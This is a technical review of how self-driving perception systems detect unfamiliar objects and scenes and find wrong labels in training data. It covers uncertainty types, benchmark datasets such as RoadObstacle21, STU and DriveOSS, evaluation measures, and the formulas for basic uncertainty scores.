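# Detecting unfamiliar scenes and wrong labels in self-driving perception: test data, uncertainty scores and safety arguments

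## Why perception systems need to recognise unfamiliar scenes and wrong labels

A self-driving vehicle's perception software turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including where the road runs, what stands or moves on it, and what each object is. Neural networks do most of this work. They learn from road recordings in which people have labelled the objects by hand, and they can fail without warning when the road ahead differs from the recordings or when some of the labels are wrong. Each problem has its own field of research. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the training data in ways that may make the network's output unreliable. Label-error detection is the task of finding wrong labels in the recordings.

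### A fixed list of classes

The main sensors are cameras and LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional point cloud. Networks perform two main tasks on data from both. Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image or every point of a scan. Object detection draws a box around each object, two-dimensional in an image and three-dimensional in a LiDAR scan, and assigns it a class and a confidence score.

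Developers fix the list of classes before training a network. One widely used list comes from Cityscapes, a set of street images, mostly from German cities, 5,000 of which have detailed pixel labels. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) defines 30 classes for annotation but excludes the rare ones from the benchmark, leaving 19. Annotators could mark unclear regions as void, but training and evaluation skip those pixels, so a network never learns to predict void.

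A perception network can give one class a fairly high probability even when a pixel fits none of its classes. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) describes how the network computes one number per class for every pixel, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The usual conversion, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The probabilities therefore always add up to one and depend only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 2, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 79%. Logits of −4, −6 and −6 also give it 79%, although all three logits are lower by 6.

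*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained to recognise only pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists, which may label a deer "car" with high confidence. Similarly, if a mattress has fallen off a trailer, a segmentation network must assign each of the mattress's pixels to one of the 19 classes, and if it labels them "road", nothing prompts the vehicle to brake. A box detector may also draw no box around the mattress, so that it is treated as background.

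Neural networks tend to stay overconfident on objects they have never seen, as *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) points out, so their confidence scores may not reveal the problem. Ordinary objects can also lead to fatal errors. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) attributes the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, to perception software that confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky.

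### Unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar conditions

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they contain the same kinds of scenes and objects as the training data. The deer and the mattress are out-of-distribution because the training labels have no class for them. The appearance of such objects is called semantic shift. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) gives the example of a kangaroo, which a dataset of ordinary city traffic will not contain.

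Covariate shift is a change in how familiar things look because of the weather, light, location or sensor. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x, stays the same. For example, a car at night is still a car, but the network may miss it. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a detector trained on the daytime images of BDD100K, an American driving dataset, performed much worse on the night-time ones. Cityscapes has a similar gap because Cordts and colleagues chose not to record in heavy rain or snow.

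A shift in the data does not always make a network perform worse. When Cordts and colleagues tested a network separately on cold, cloudy days, it scored 4.5 percentage points higher than on the whole test set, probably because the light was softer. An OOD detector that flagged every cloudy day would be correctly detecting a statistical difference, but its warnings would be useless to the driver.

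The distinction between the two shifts matters in practice because a detector for one can miss the other. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) examined two segmentation methods built to find novel objects, U3HS and Prior2Former. Both consistently found frisbees and bears in everyday photographs. The paper also tested them on whole street scenes from India, with Cityscapes as the familiar data. At the threshold that catches 95% of the Indian scenes, U3HS also flagged 99.67% of the familiar ones, and Prior2Former flagged 93.96%. A Gaussian mixture model, which estimates how densely the training data fill the region around a new input, flagged only 0.79%. U3HS did worse than guessing, giving the familiar scene a higher unfamiliarity score than the Indian one in about nine out of ten pairs. Indian streets also carry vehicles that have no Cityscapes class,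 such as auto-rickshaws, so the test does not isolate covariate shift, but the gap between the methods is far too wide for those vehicles to explain it.

Auto-rickshaws also show where the definitions are imprecise. Chan and colleagues count an object as anomalous only if it fits no class definition in the training data, so a car in a novel colour does not qualify. They concede that the boundary between car, van and rickshaw is fuzzy, so they added a second task, which is to detect anything on the drivable road, whatever its class.

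An input may lie outside the conditions a system is designed for, or within them but poorly covered by the training data. Engineers specify these conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, as an operational design domain (ODD), which the training data never cover completely. Hodge and colleagues explain the difference with traffic signs. For a vehicle developed for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples for the network to learn the sign, which makes it out-of-distribution (OOD) for the network. The network may also fail on a sign that the data cover adequately, because something went wrong in training. A detector that only measures distance from the training data cannot be relied on to catch this last kind of failure.

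### Missing objects, misplaced boxes, wrong classes

Labels are often wrong. A label error is a single wrong annotation, which can be a missing object, a misplaced box or mask, or a wrong class. Label noise is the overall presence of such errors in a dataset. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes, who reported all of these errors. The interviewees blamed tired annotators, weak checks and vague class boundaries. For example, one annotator might label a vehicle a van and another a truck, and nobody had settled whether a pedestrian on a scooter counts as relevant. A verification expert at a carmaker added that nobody can write annotation guidelines for unknown scenarios. Unfamiliar objects that appear in the recordings therefore lead to label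 errors too.

The best source for counts of label errors is *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). Crowd workers re-annotated four datasets, including two driving datasets, Cityscapes and the older KITTI, which was recorded around Karlsruhe. At least 11 people judged the class of each object, and the researchers compared the results with the original boxes. One count includes every object on which at least half of the judgements agreed, and a stricter one includes only objects at least 40 pixels high with 80% agreement. Percentages are relative to the number of original labels.

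| Dataset and type of error | All objects, 50% agreement | At least 40 pixels high, 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, missing | 22,710 (57.4%) | 961 (2.4%) |
| KITTI, misplaced box | 7,167 (18.1%) | 2,174 (5.5%) |
| KITTI, wrong class | 1,026 (2.6%) | 479 (1.2%) |
| Cityscapes, missing | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,229 (3.6%) |
| Cityscapes, misplaced box | 2,385 (3.8%) | 1,318 (2.1%) |
| Cityscapes, wrong class | 85 (0.1%) | 56 (0.1%) |

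The 57% for KITTI includes objects in "don't care" regions, which KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabelled. These objects account for part of the drop between the columns, and small or doubtful objects account for most of the rest. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing objects are the main kind of label error. On the strict count, this is true for Cityscapes but not for KITTI, where misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones by more than two to one. Wrong classes are rare on either count.

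Label errors harm training because the network learns from them. If a pedestrian has no box, for example, the training procedure treats that pedestrian as background. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) randomly deleted half of the boxes from KITTI's training labels. Average precision (AP) for cars, the area under the precision-recall curve, fell modestly, from 0.629 to 0.518. However, random deletion is a mild test, because for every deleted car a similar one keeps its box. Real annotators repeatedly miss small, half-hidden and crowded objects, which could teach a network to ignore them consistently. Errors in boxes and errors in classes may matter about equally. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) found that both had comparable effects on KITTI, in experiments where only a tenth of the images had labels.

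In testing, wrong labels distort the score. If an annotator missed a pedestrian, the benchmark counts a false alarm when a detector finds that pedestrian and no error when it doesn't. Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors against both the original and the corrected labels. On Cityscapes, the corrected labels raised the AP of YOLOv8-L, a widely used detector, from 38.1 to 44.4. On KITTI, they lowered it from 74.7 to 26.7, while Grounding DINO, which takes its classes from a text prompt instead of a fixed list, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first among six detectors. Part of YOLOv8-L's fall is an artefact, because it was trained on labels that left the "don't care" regions empty and then tested on labels that filled them in. Even so, nobody could have predicted from the original scores whether the corrections would raise or lower them.

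### Ambiguous data and missing experience

Both fields rely on estimates of how uncertain a network is, and researchers divide that uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review by engineers at Bosch, lists its causes in driving as sensor noise, objects that hide one another, distance, rain, fog, snow and blocked sensors. Epistemic uncertainty comes from training the network on too few examples of the kind of input it is given.

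Suppose ten networks, trained separately on the same data, classify a vehicle, and their average output is 50% car and 50% van. That is one bit of uncertainty, and it can arise in different ways. If every network assigns 50% to each class, perhaps because the vehicle is a blur at 150 metres, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If five networks output 100% car and the other five output 100% van, all the uncertainty is epistemic, because the networks have learned different rules for a case that the training data did not settle.

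Epistemic uncertainty is the natural signal for OOD detection. Kendall and Gal argue that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, a network fails to recognise a footpath, and epistemic uncertainty rises there but aleatoric uncertainty does not. Aleatoric uncertainty is more relevant to labels. It is high where two careful annotators may disagree, so a mismatch there between the label and the network's prediction is weak evidence that the label is wrong. Modelling aleatoric uncertainty can also reduce the harm that wrong labels do in training. Kendall and Gal let the network predict its own noise level, which gives less weight to examples it cannot fit, including mislabelled ones.

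The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less reliable than the definitions suggest. *Position* (2025), a position paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites results in which aleatoric estimates detected OOD inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones. Epistemic uncertainty is usually described as the part that more data removes, but this does not hold either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the answer depends on one hidden bit that no amount of ordinary deployment data reveals, although a single observation of another kind does. Similarly, a flat sheet of cardboard on the road and a concrete slab might look identical in camera images, so that more footage would not help to distinguish them but one reading from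 a different sensor might. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that the field still has no universally accepted definition of the two. The terms give developers useful names for causes of uncertainty, but developers need to test which cause a given score responds to.

### In the vehicle and at the desk

OOD detection runs in the moving vehicle as part of a runtime monitor, a component that checks the perception system's output during the drive and can reject it or raise an alarm. A missed alarm may lead to a collision, and a false one may cause needless braking. The monitor has no ground truth to check against, and it must process every frame within milliseconds on a computer that is also running other tasks. Because of these limits, Nitsch and colleagues rule out Monte Carlo dropout, a popular way to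 estimate epistemic uncertainty that runs the network many times on the same input (100 times in their comparison).

Label-error detection runs offline on recordings, where it can compare the network's output with a label, run for hours and refer cases to a human reviewer. Mistakes matter less than they do during driving, since a reviewer can dismiss a false suspicion in a few seconds. The main constraint is how many suspicions people can check. On KITTI, Penquitt and colleagues found that reviewing every detection without a matching label would uncover 99.99% of the label errors, but fewer than two suspicions in a hundred would be correct. Methods that select more narrowly miss some of the errors. Penquitt (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, found that 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that even the best automatic methods missed up to 66%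 of those errors.

Detecting unfamiliar scenes and finding wrong labels often both start from the network's class probabilities, its confidence in each box and its internal features. High confidence in a "pedestrian" box is a reason to accept the detection while the vehicle is driving, but when developers check recorded data, it is a reason to suspect the label if nothing is labelled there. Low confidence may indicate an unknown object in either setting, and *The Road to Safety* describes how developers use it to choose the recorded images most worth labelling next.

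Using a network's output to detect both unfamiliar scenes and wrong labels has a drawback, because the network may have learned from those same wrong labels. If annotators always overlooked distant cyclists, the network may overlook them too, and its output will then match the label and raise no warning. The two problems also look alike in the network's output. Hodge and colleagues cite a test of 20 out-of-distribution (OOD) detection algorithms in which many could not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that the network had misclassified.

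### The order of work

A developer starts by specifying the operational design domain (ODD) and a measurable requirement for the out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. Hodge and colleagues ask for a stated false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, whereas many projects would just write "robust". The developer then gathers test data with unfamiliar objects and conditions absent from training, and chooses a score and detectors, one for strange objects and probably another for strange scenes. The labels need cleaning before anyone relies on the results, most urgently those in the test set, because every later comparison depends on them. It makes sense to set the alarm threshold and decide how the vehicle responds to an alarm only after these steps.

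All of this goes as evidence into the safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After approval, the vehicle drives on public roads, and the recalls and investigations of 2026 belong to this stage. The developer should then use the monitor's alarms to find new scenes to label and add to the data. Experts interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said that feedback to annotators is often weak. A quality expert at an annotation supplier called the feedback loop the most striking thing missing from the process, because without it annotators could not adjust their approach while they worked and repeated their mistakes.

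## Choosing test data and measures for unfamiliar objects

Testing a detector for unfamiliar objects requires recordings of such objects, with labels that mark where they are. Ordinary driving supplies very few. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, cite an American estimate that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year between 2011 and 2014. Yet several hours of driving on public roads gave them only two of the 70 sequences in their dataset, and they staged the other 68. Other researchers have pasted objects into images, collected photographs from the web, treated a known class as unknown, or generated scenes by computer. The choice of method and the choice of measure both affect what a good result means.

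### Measures that count pixels

A segmentation detector assigns an OOD score to every pixel of an image or every point of a LiDAR scan. The developer picks a threshold, and the detector flags everything above it. Recall is the share of unknown pixels that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are unknown. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision, so researchers mostly report measures that do not depend on one hand-picked threshold.

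Average precision (AP), also called AUPRC, is the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector that guesses at random gets an AP equal to the share of unknown pixels in the data. AUROC is the probability that a random unknown pixel scores higher than a random familiar one, so random guessing gives 50% on any dataset. FPR95 is the share of familiar pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the unknown pixels.

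AUROC can be high even when nearly all of a detector's alarms are false. A typical scan in STU has about 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to unknown objects. Suppose 50 do, and a detector has an FPR95 of 1%. It flags about 1,000 familiar points to catch 48 unknown ones, so its precision is below 5%, although its AUROC could be above 99%. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, prefer AP to AUROC because familiar pixels far outnumber unknown ones. They also pool the pixels of all test images before computing the measures, which keeps one odd image from changing the result much but gives more weight to images with large objects.

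### Measures that count objects

Suppose an image contains an unknown truck of 20,000 pixels and an unknown ball of 200. A detector that finds only the truck has flagged 20,000 of the 20,200 unknown pixels, a recall of 99%. If we count objects instead, its recall is 50%. FPR95 does not reveal the missed ball either, because finding the truck alone is enough to reach 95% pixel recall.

For this reason Chan and colleagues added measures for components to their benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan. A component is a patch of connected pixels with the same label. For each true component *k*, let *P* be all the predicted components that overlap it, and let *A* be the pixels of all the other true components. The adjusted intersection over union is then

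sIoU(*k*) = |*k* ∩ *P*| / |(*k* ∪ *P*) \ *A*|.

Removing *A* avoids penalising a detector for covering two neighbouring objects with one prediction. If a single prediction exactly covers two boxes of equal size, ordinary intersection over union (IoU) gives each box 50%, whereas sIoU gives each 100%. Chan and colleagues accept this because a vehicle mainly has to identify where it cannot drive.

A true component counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold τ. A predicted component counts as a false alarm if the share of its pixels that lie on unknown objects, its positive predictive value (PPV), is τ or less. Component F1 combines the counts:

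F1(τ) = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP),

where TP is the number of true components found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. Chan and colleagues average F1 over eleven values of τ, from 0.25 to 0.75. For the truck and the ball, a perfect outline of the truck gives one hit and one miss, so F1 is 67%. Three false patches on the road would cut it to 33%, however small they were.

The benchmark's default procedure sets the detection threshold at the value that gives the best pixel-level F1 on the test set itself. A vehicle has no true labels from which to find that value, so the component results somewhat overstate how well a detector would perform on the road. The procedure also deletes predicted patches below 500 pixels in the anomaly track and below 50 in the obstacle track, so in the anomaly track it would delete the 200-pixel ball even if the detector had found it. Teams can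 avoid both steps by submitting their own masks.

### Objects placed on a real road

Lost and Found, published in 2016, was one of the first benchmarks for unknown objects. Its makers placed objects on German streets and filmed them with a camera setup like that of Cityscapes. Chan and colleagues report that the test set has 1,203 images, all in clear weather, and nine types of object. The labels mark only the road surface and the objects. They also class children and bicycles as unknown, although Cityscapes contains both, so Chan and colleagues made a filtered version of 1,043 images, LostAndFound-NoKnown. Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a separate revision with 275 test and 100 validation images, extends the labels to familiar regions beyond the road.

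Staging gives researchers real sensor data and control over what appears, but it limits them to objects they can carry, which rules out a deer or an overturned lorry. For STU, two spotters watched a quiet road, a third person set out the objects, and a fourth drove past at no more than 50 km/h. Whenever a vehicle approached, the team stopped recording and removed the object. Staged datasets also tend to be less varied than their size suggests, because researchers take many frames from a few videos.

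SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track, RoadObstacle21, has fewer images but more variety. It contains 327 images from Switzerland and Germany, taken in clear weather, in snow and at night. They show 31 types of object, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Chan and colleagues left another 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather out of their experiments. Obstacles count even if they belong to known classes, and the evaluation ignores everything outside the road.

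In test data, the background matters as much as the objects. One method Chan and colleagues tested, learned embedding density, estimates how common a pixel's internal features were in Cityscapes. It reached an AP of 61.7% on LostAndFound-NoKnown but only 0.8% on RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to the road surfaces, which vary far more in RoadObstacle21. A developer who had tested only on Lost and Found would have learned only that the method finds unknown objects on streets that look like Cityscapes.

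The best method on RoadObstacle21 in 2021 trained the network to be as uncertain as possible about stand-in objects. It had an AP of 85.1% and an FPR95 of 0.8%, but a component F1 of only 54.2%. Detectors have improved since then, and which one ranks first now depends on the measure. In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, the method with the highest AP (95.1%) has an F1 of 57.4%, while another has an AP of 92.0% and an F1 of 78.4%.

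### Photographs from the web

Web photographs supply objects that are hard to stage, such as animals and strange vehicles. The earlier RoadAnomaly collection has 60 images. Chan and colleagues removed the poor ones, corrected labels and added 68 photographs to make RoadAnomaly21, the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 test images from around the world, with 26 types of unknown object. Each image shows a different scene, in clear weather or snow. An object anywhere in the image counts as unknown if it fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. The labels exclude mountains, water and street lights from the evaluation because they are not the anomalies of interest.

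Web photographs are rarely taken from the windscreen of a car. Shoeb and colleagues left RoadAnomaly out of their comparison because its camera height and viewpoint differ so much from those of Cityscapes that a detector may react to the viewpoint. Photographers also usually point the camera at the strange object, so it appears large in the image. Unknown objects fill 13.8% of the pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.12% in RoadObstacle21.

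This difference in size makes AP values from the two tracks hard to compare. If ignored pixels are left out, random guessing would give an AP of about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues tested a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a pixel's features lie from those of the known classes. Its AP was nearly the same on both tracks, 20.0% and 20.9%, but this is hardly better than guessing on RoadAnomaly21's web photographs and almost 70 times the AP of guessing on RoadObstacle21's staged obstacles.

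The main baseline finding on RoadAnomaly21 is that methods score much higher on pixels than on components. The best method reached a pixel-level AP of 85.5% and FPR95 of 15.0%, but a component F1 of 34.5%. Scoring by the network's highest class probability gave an AP of 28.0% and an F1 of 5.9%.

WildDash, an older driving benchmark, includes 15 images from other domains in which every pixel should be marked as unfamiliar. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that none of these images shows an unknown object in an otherwise normal scene. They therefore don't test whether a system can pick out such an object.

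### Pasted objects and withheld classes

Pasting unfamiliar objects into existing images takes little work, and the exact pixels each object covers are known. Fishyscapes Static pastes objects from unrelated datasets into Cityscapes street scenes, and has 1,000 test and 30 validation images. The objects often do not match the street in brightness, colour and scale, so a detector may succeed by noticing the edit. Many detectors also learn from images with pasted objects, a form of outlier exposure. Shoeb and colleagues therefore exclude Fishyscapes Static, since such a detector may have learned what pasted objects look like and may still fail on real ones.

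BDD-Anomaly avoids artificial images by treating the BDD100K classes bicycle, motorcycle and train as unknown and removing images that contain them from the training data. The test set has 810 American street scenes, including snow, rain and night, with pixel labels for 1,231 unknown components. All the objects are real and appear in their usual places.

However, three classes offer very little variety, and motorcycles look a lot like other objects the network was trained on. A more basic problem is that nobody would deploy the tested network, because a vehicle needs to recognise bicycles. A developer has to train a second network without the withheld classes and hope that the result carries over to the deployed one. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) also uses a version of the test that withholds only trains and motorcycles and keeps bicycles as a known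 class, so results on the two versions are not comparable.

A related method is to search existing recordings for unusual objects. CODA (2022) did this with the driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE, and provides bounding boxes for 1,500 frames. The objects occurred naturally, but some, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also be in the training data. Nekrasov and colleagues consider this overlap acceptable for open-set segmentation, which assigns known classes while also marking unknown objects, but not for a strict anomaly test.

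### Simulated and generated scenes

A simulator can put any object anywhere and label it without error. StreetHazards has 1,500 test images from 150 sequences in two simulated towns. Chan and colleagues object that such images are not realistic. The roads and houses, as well as the objects, would be unfamiliar to a network trained on camera images, so StreetHazards also provides simulated training data.

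*ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses image generators instead. It first generates a street scene from a segmentation map and a short text describing the place and weather. A second network chooses a box on the drivable area, scaled so that nearer objects are larger. A generator then paints a sofa, a dog or another object into the box, and a segmentation model outlines the object to produce the label. The dataset has 10,230 training images and 1,200 test images, with 93 types of object, six kinds of scene and six conditions (clear, rain, fog, snow, cloud and night).

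Four detectors achieved average APs between 51.0% and 80.5% on ClimaOoD's test images. The weakest, RbA, had an AP of 89.4% on RoadAnomaly21, so ClimaOoD is harder for it, but it is unclear whether the objects or the generated images cause the difficulty. Liu and colleagues checked realism by comparing uncertainty scores on generated and real images, and found correlations of 0.86 and 0.87. These correlations are encouraging, but they do not show whether a detector would miss the same objects on a real road.

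Liu and colleagues also state that average FPR95 rose from 7.8% in clear weather to 11.0% in adverse weather, but averaging their own results over the four detectors and six kinds of scene gives 14.5% and 15.4%. The kind of scene made a much larger difference than the weather. In clear conditions, RbA's FPR95 was 20% on motorways and 35% in tunnels. Liu and colleagues selected the test images from the training set, so anyone who trains a detector on ClimaOoD should first remove those images.

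Real images in varied weather are scarcer. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) describes its benchmark, ComsAmy, as the first explicitly designed to include diverse weather. BDD-Anomaly already had rain, snow and night scenes, but only three types of unknown object. ComsAmy's 468 images contain a wider range of unknown objects.

### Separate objects, and familiar classes in the same test

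A component measure may treat several cows standing together on a road as one patch. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives every unknown object in RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found its own mask and box. The combined test set has 787 images. It uses Cityscapes as the familiar data and ignores ambiguous regions such as bridges and the backs of street signs.

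OoDIS uses instance AP, which differs from pixel AP. A predicted object counts as correct only if its mask overlaps a true object with an IoU above a set value. Varying the confidence threshold gives a precision-recall curve, and instance AP is the area under this curve, averaged over IoU values from 50% to 95%. Objects as small as 10 pixels count, and all objects have equal weight regardless of size.

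Detectors did far worse on this test. The best of three, UGainS, had a mean AP of 25.2%, falling to 11.4% on the crowded scenes of RoadAnomaly21. U3HS, which had also failed on whole Indian street scenes, scored 0.2%. It was the only one of the three trained without stand-in objects. UGainS also used a large general-purpose segmentation model to outline the objects, so its lead does not come only from better recognition of unknown objects.

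With all the camera datasets that use Cityscapes as familiar data, a detector's failure may be due to the object or to the unfamiliar street around it. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) presents ISSU, a dataset of Indian street scenes that lets a developer separate the two causes. It includes training and test images, with 19 known classes and an anomaly label. In the in-domain test, the network trains on ISSU, so only the objects are unfamiliar. In the cross-domain test, it trains on Cityscapes and is tested on the same Indian streets. Other parts of the dataset cover low light, a change of camera and video sequences.

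Laskar and colleagues report as their main finding that current methods most need to improve at coping with a new domain and at segmenting small and large objects. The finding about large objects is a useful warning because pixel measures already favour them.

ISSU labels known and unknown objects in the same images, so evaluators can also use it to check whether a detector harms ordinary segmentation. They measure this with open IoU, replacing the network's class with "unknown" wherever the OOD score exceeds the threshold and then computing the IoU of each known class. If the detector wrongly rejects half of a pedestrian, the IoU of the pedestrian class falls. *SAFe* (2026), which proposes a new anomaly detector, reports open IoU on ISSU at two thresholds, one that catches 95% of unknown pixels and one that flags 5% of familiar pixels. It also reports TPR5, the share of unknown pixels caught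 when 5% of familiar pixels are flagged. TPR5 is more relevant than FPR95 to a developer with a fixed limit on false alarms.

### Unknown objects in LiDAR scans

STU was recorded with a 128-beam LiDAR and eight cameras in urban and rural areas. Of its 70 sequences with unknown objects, 19 (1,960 scans) are for validation and 51 (8,022 scans) form a closed test set. Two more sequences without anomalies help to train and check the network on familiar objects. Every unknown object has its own label. To count as unknown, an object must lie on the road or otherwise endanger the vehicle, and must be absent from the training data. For the second condition, Nekrasov and colleagues checked the catch-all classes of existing datasets, which contain objects such as benches and rubbish bins, and labelled similar objects in their scenes as "ignore".

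Most objects in STU are less than a metre high and have fewer than 50 LiDAR points on average. The labels extend to 150 metres, but the evaluation stops at 50 metres and leaves out objects with fewer than five points. At 100 km/h a vehicle covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, so a good result on STU would not show that a detector can detect debris early enough on a motorway.

No method has performed well so far. A deep ensemble of three separately trained networks did best at point level, with an AUROC of 86.7%, an FPR95 of 58.1% and an AP of 5.2%. Scoring each point by its highest logit gave almost the same AUROC, 84.5%, but an AP below 1%. In one example, the network confidently labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle.

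At the object level, the ranking of these two methods depends on whether the measure counts false alarms. Unknown quality (UQ) multiplies the average IoU of the objects found by the share of true objects found. Panoptic quality (PQ) replaces that share with TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN), which also counts false alarms. The highest-logit score led on UQ, with 21.7% against 14.2% for the ensemble, but trailed on PQ, with 1.8% against 8.8%. These results imply about 90 false objects for every real one that the highest-logit score found, and about 12 for the ensemble, which is too many for a vehicle to drive with either method.

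*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) adds varied weather, darkness and full labels for familiar classes. It contains 52 scenes recorded with a 128-beam LiDAR and six cameras in clear weather, cloud, rain and snow, and at night. Nineteen scenes contain only familiar objects. The other 33, recorded at different places, also contain unfamiliar ones, and 16 of those 33 form the test set. The dataset has 12,661 labelled LiDAR frames in total.

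Yan and colleagues call DriveOSS the first real-world multi-sensor dataset designed for 3D anomaly segmentation and open-set semantic segmentation, but STU came first for anomaly segmentation. STU appeared in 2025 with real LiDAR and camera recordings. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, calls it the first public dataset for the task, and Yan and colleagues place it "among the first" elsewhere in their paper. Compared with STU, DriveOSS is still the first such dataset for open-set semantic segmentation, because STU merges all familiar objects in its anomaly scenes into one class. DriveOSS keeps 19 classes in its anomaly scenes, so a developer can check whether a detector finds a fallen ladder and still recognises the cyclist beside it.

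DriveOSS defines "unknown" more loosely than STU does. Anything outside the 19 classes counts if it lies on or right next to the drivable surface, but permanent fixtures further away do not. A bin at the kerb can therefore be unknown while one across the pavement is ignored. Yan and colleagues also train on SemanticKITTI, an older LiDAR dataset whose catch-all class includes bins and advertising posts, so some of the small bins and advertising signs labelled unknown in DriveOSS are probably not new to the network.

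The test set also has little data for each condition other than clear weather. Rain, snow, cloud and night have two test sequences each, while clear weather has eight. Those eight contain 77% of all unknown points in the test set, compared with 4% for night. Pooled results therefore mostly reflect clear weather. A developer who cares about snow needs to compute the measures separately for the snow sequences, although two sequences are very few.

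On the whole test set, Yan and colleagues obtained the best AUROC (91.7%) and the best FPR95 (32.7%) with LIDO, a detector built for LiDAR anomalies, but its AP was only 4.4%. Another detector had the highest AP, 12.6%, but its FPR95 was 100%, so it would have to flag every familiar point to catch 95% of the unknown ones. For the open-set test, Yan and colleagues fixed the threshold on validation data, as a developer would have to do in practice. LIDO's mean IoU on known classes then fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, and its IoU for unknown objects was 1.1%.

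### Matching the data and the measure to the question

No single dataset covers everything a developer needs to find out, and AP alone would hide many of the failures described above. The table gives a starting point for common questions.

| What the developer wants to know | Dataset | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the detector find obstacles on the road, including small ones? | RoadObstacle21 | Component F1, with FPR95 |
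| Does it find strange objects anywhere, in many different places? | RoadAnomaly21 | Component F1, with AP compared to guessing |
| Does it find unknown objects on streets like those in Cityscapes? | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, LostAndFound-NoKnown | AP and FPR95 |
| Can it tell one unknown object from the next? | OoDIS | Instance AP |
| How much worse is it in an unfamiliar country? | ISSU, trained in-domain and on Cityscapes | Difference in AP and FPR95 |
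| How much does it find within a fixed limit on false alarms? | ISSU | TPR5 |
| Does rejecting unknown objects harm the known classes? | ISSU for cameras, DriveOSS for LiDAR | Open IoU, with IoU for unknown objects reported separately |
| Does a LiDAR detector find small debris within 50 metres? | STU | PQ and UQ together, with AP |
| Does a LiDAR detector still work in rain, in snow or at night? | DriveOSS, each condition separately | AP and FPR95 |
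| Which combinations of object, scene and weather deserve a real test? | ClimaOoD | AP and FPR95 for each combination |

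## Computing an uncertainty score

An OOD score reduces what a perception network computes to one number per pixel, object or frame. Scores differ mainly in whether they are computed from the class probabilities, the logits, the internal features, the disagreement between several networks, or a second network's reconstruction of the image. The formulas below are for a single pixel but also apply to a LiDAR point or a detected object. Logarithms are natural, so entropies are in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

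### Class probabilities

Let *fₖ* be the logit of class *k* and *pₖ* = exp(*fₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*fⱼ*) its softmax probability. The oldest score in common use, maximum softmax probability, takes the probability of the most likely class and turns it round:

score = 1 − maxₖ *pₖ*.

Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the highest:

H(*p*) = −Σₖ *pₖ* log *pₖ*.

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and log *K* when *K* classes share it equally. The network already computes the probabilities, so both scores take almost no extra computation, and a developer can use them on a network bought from a supplier.

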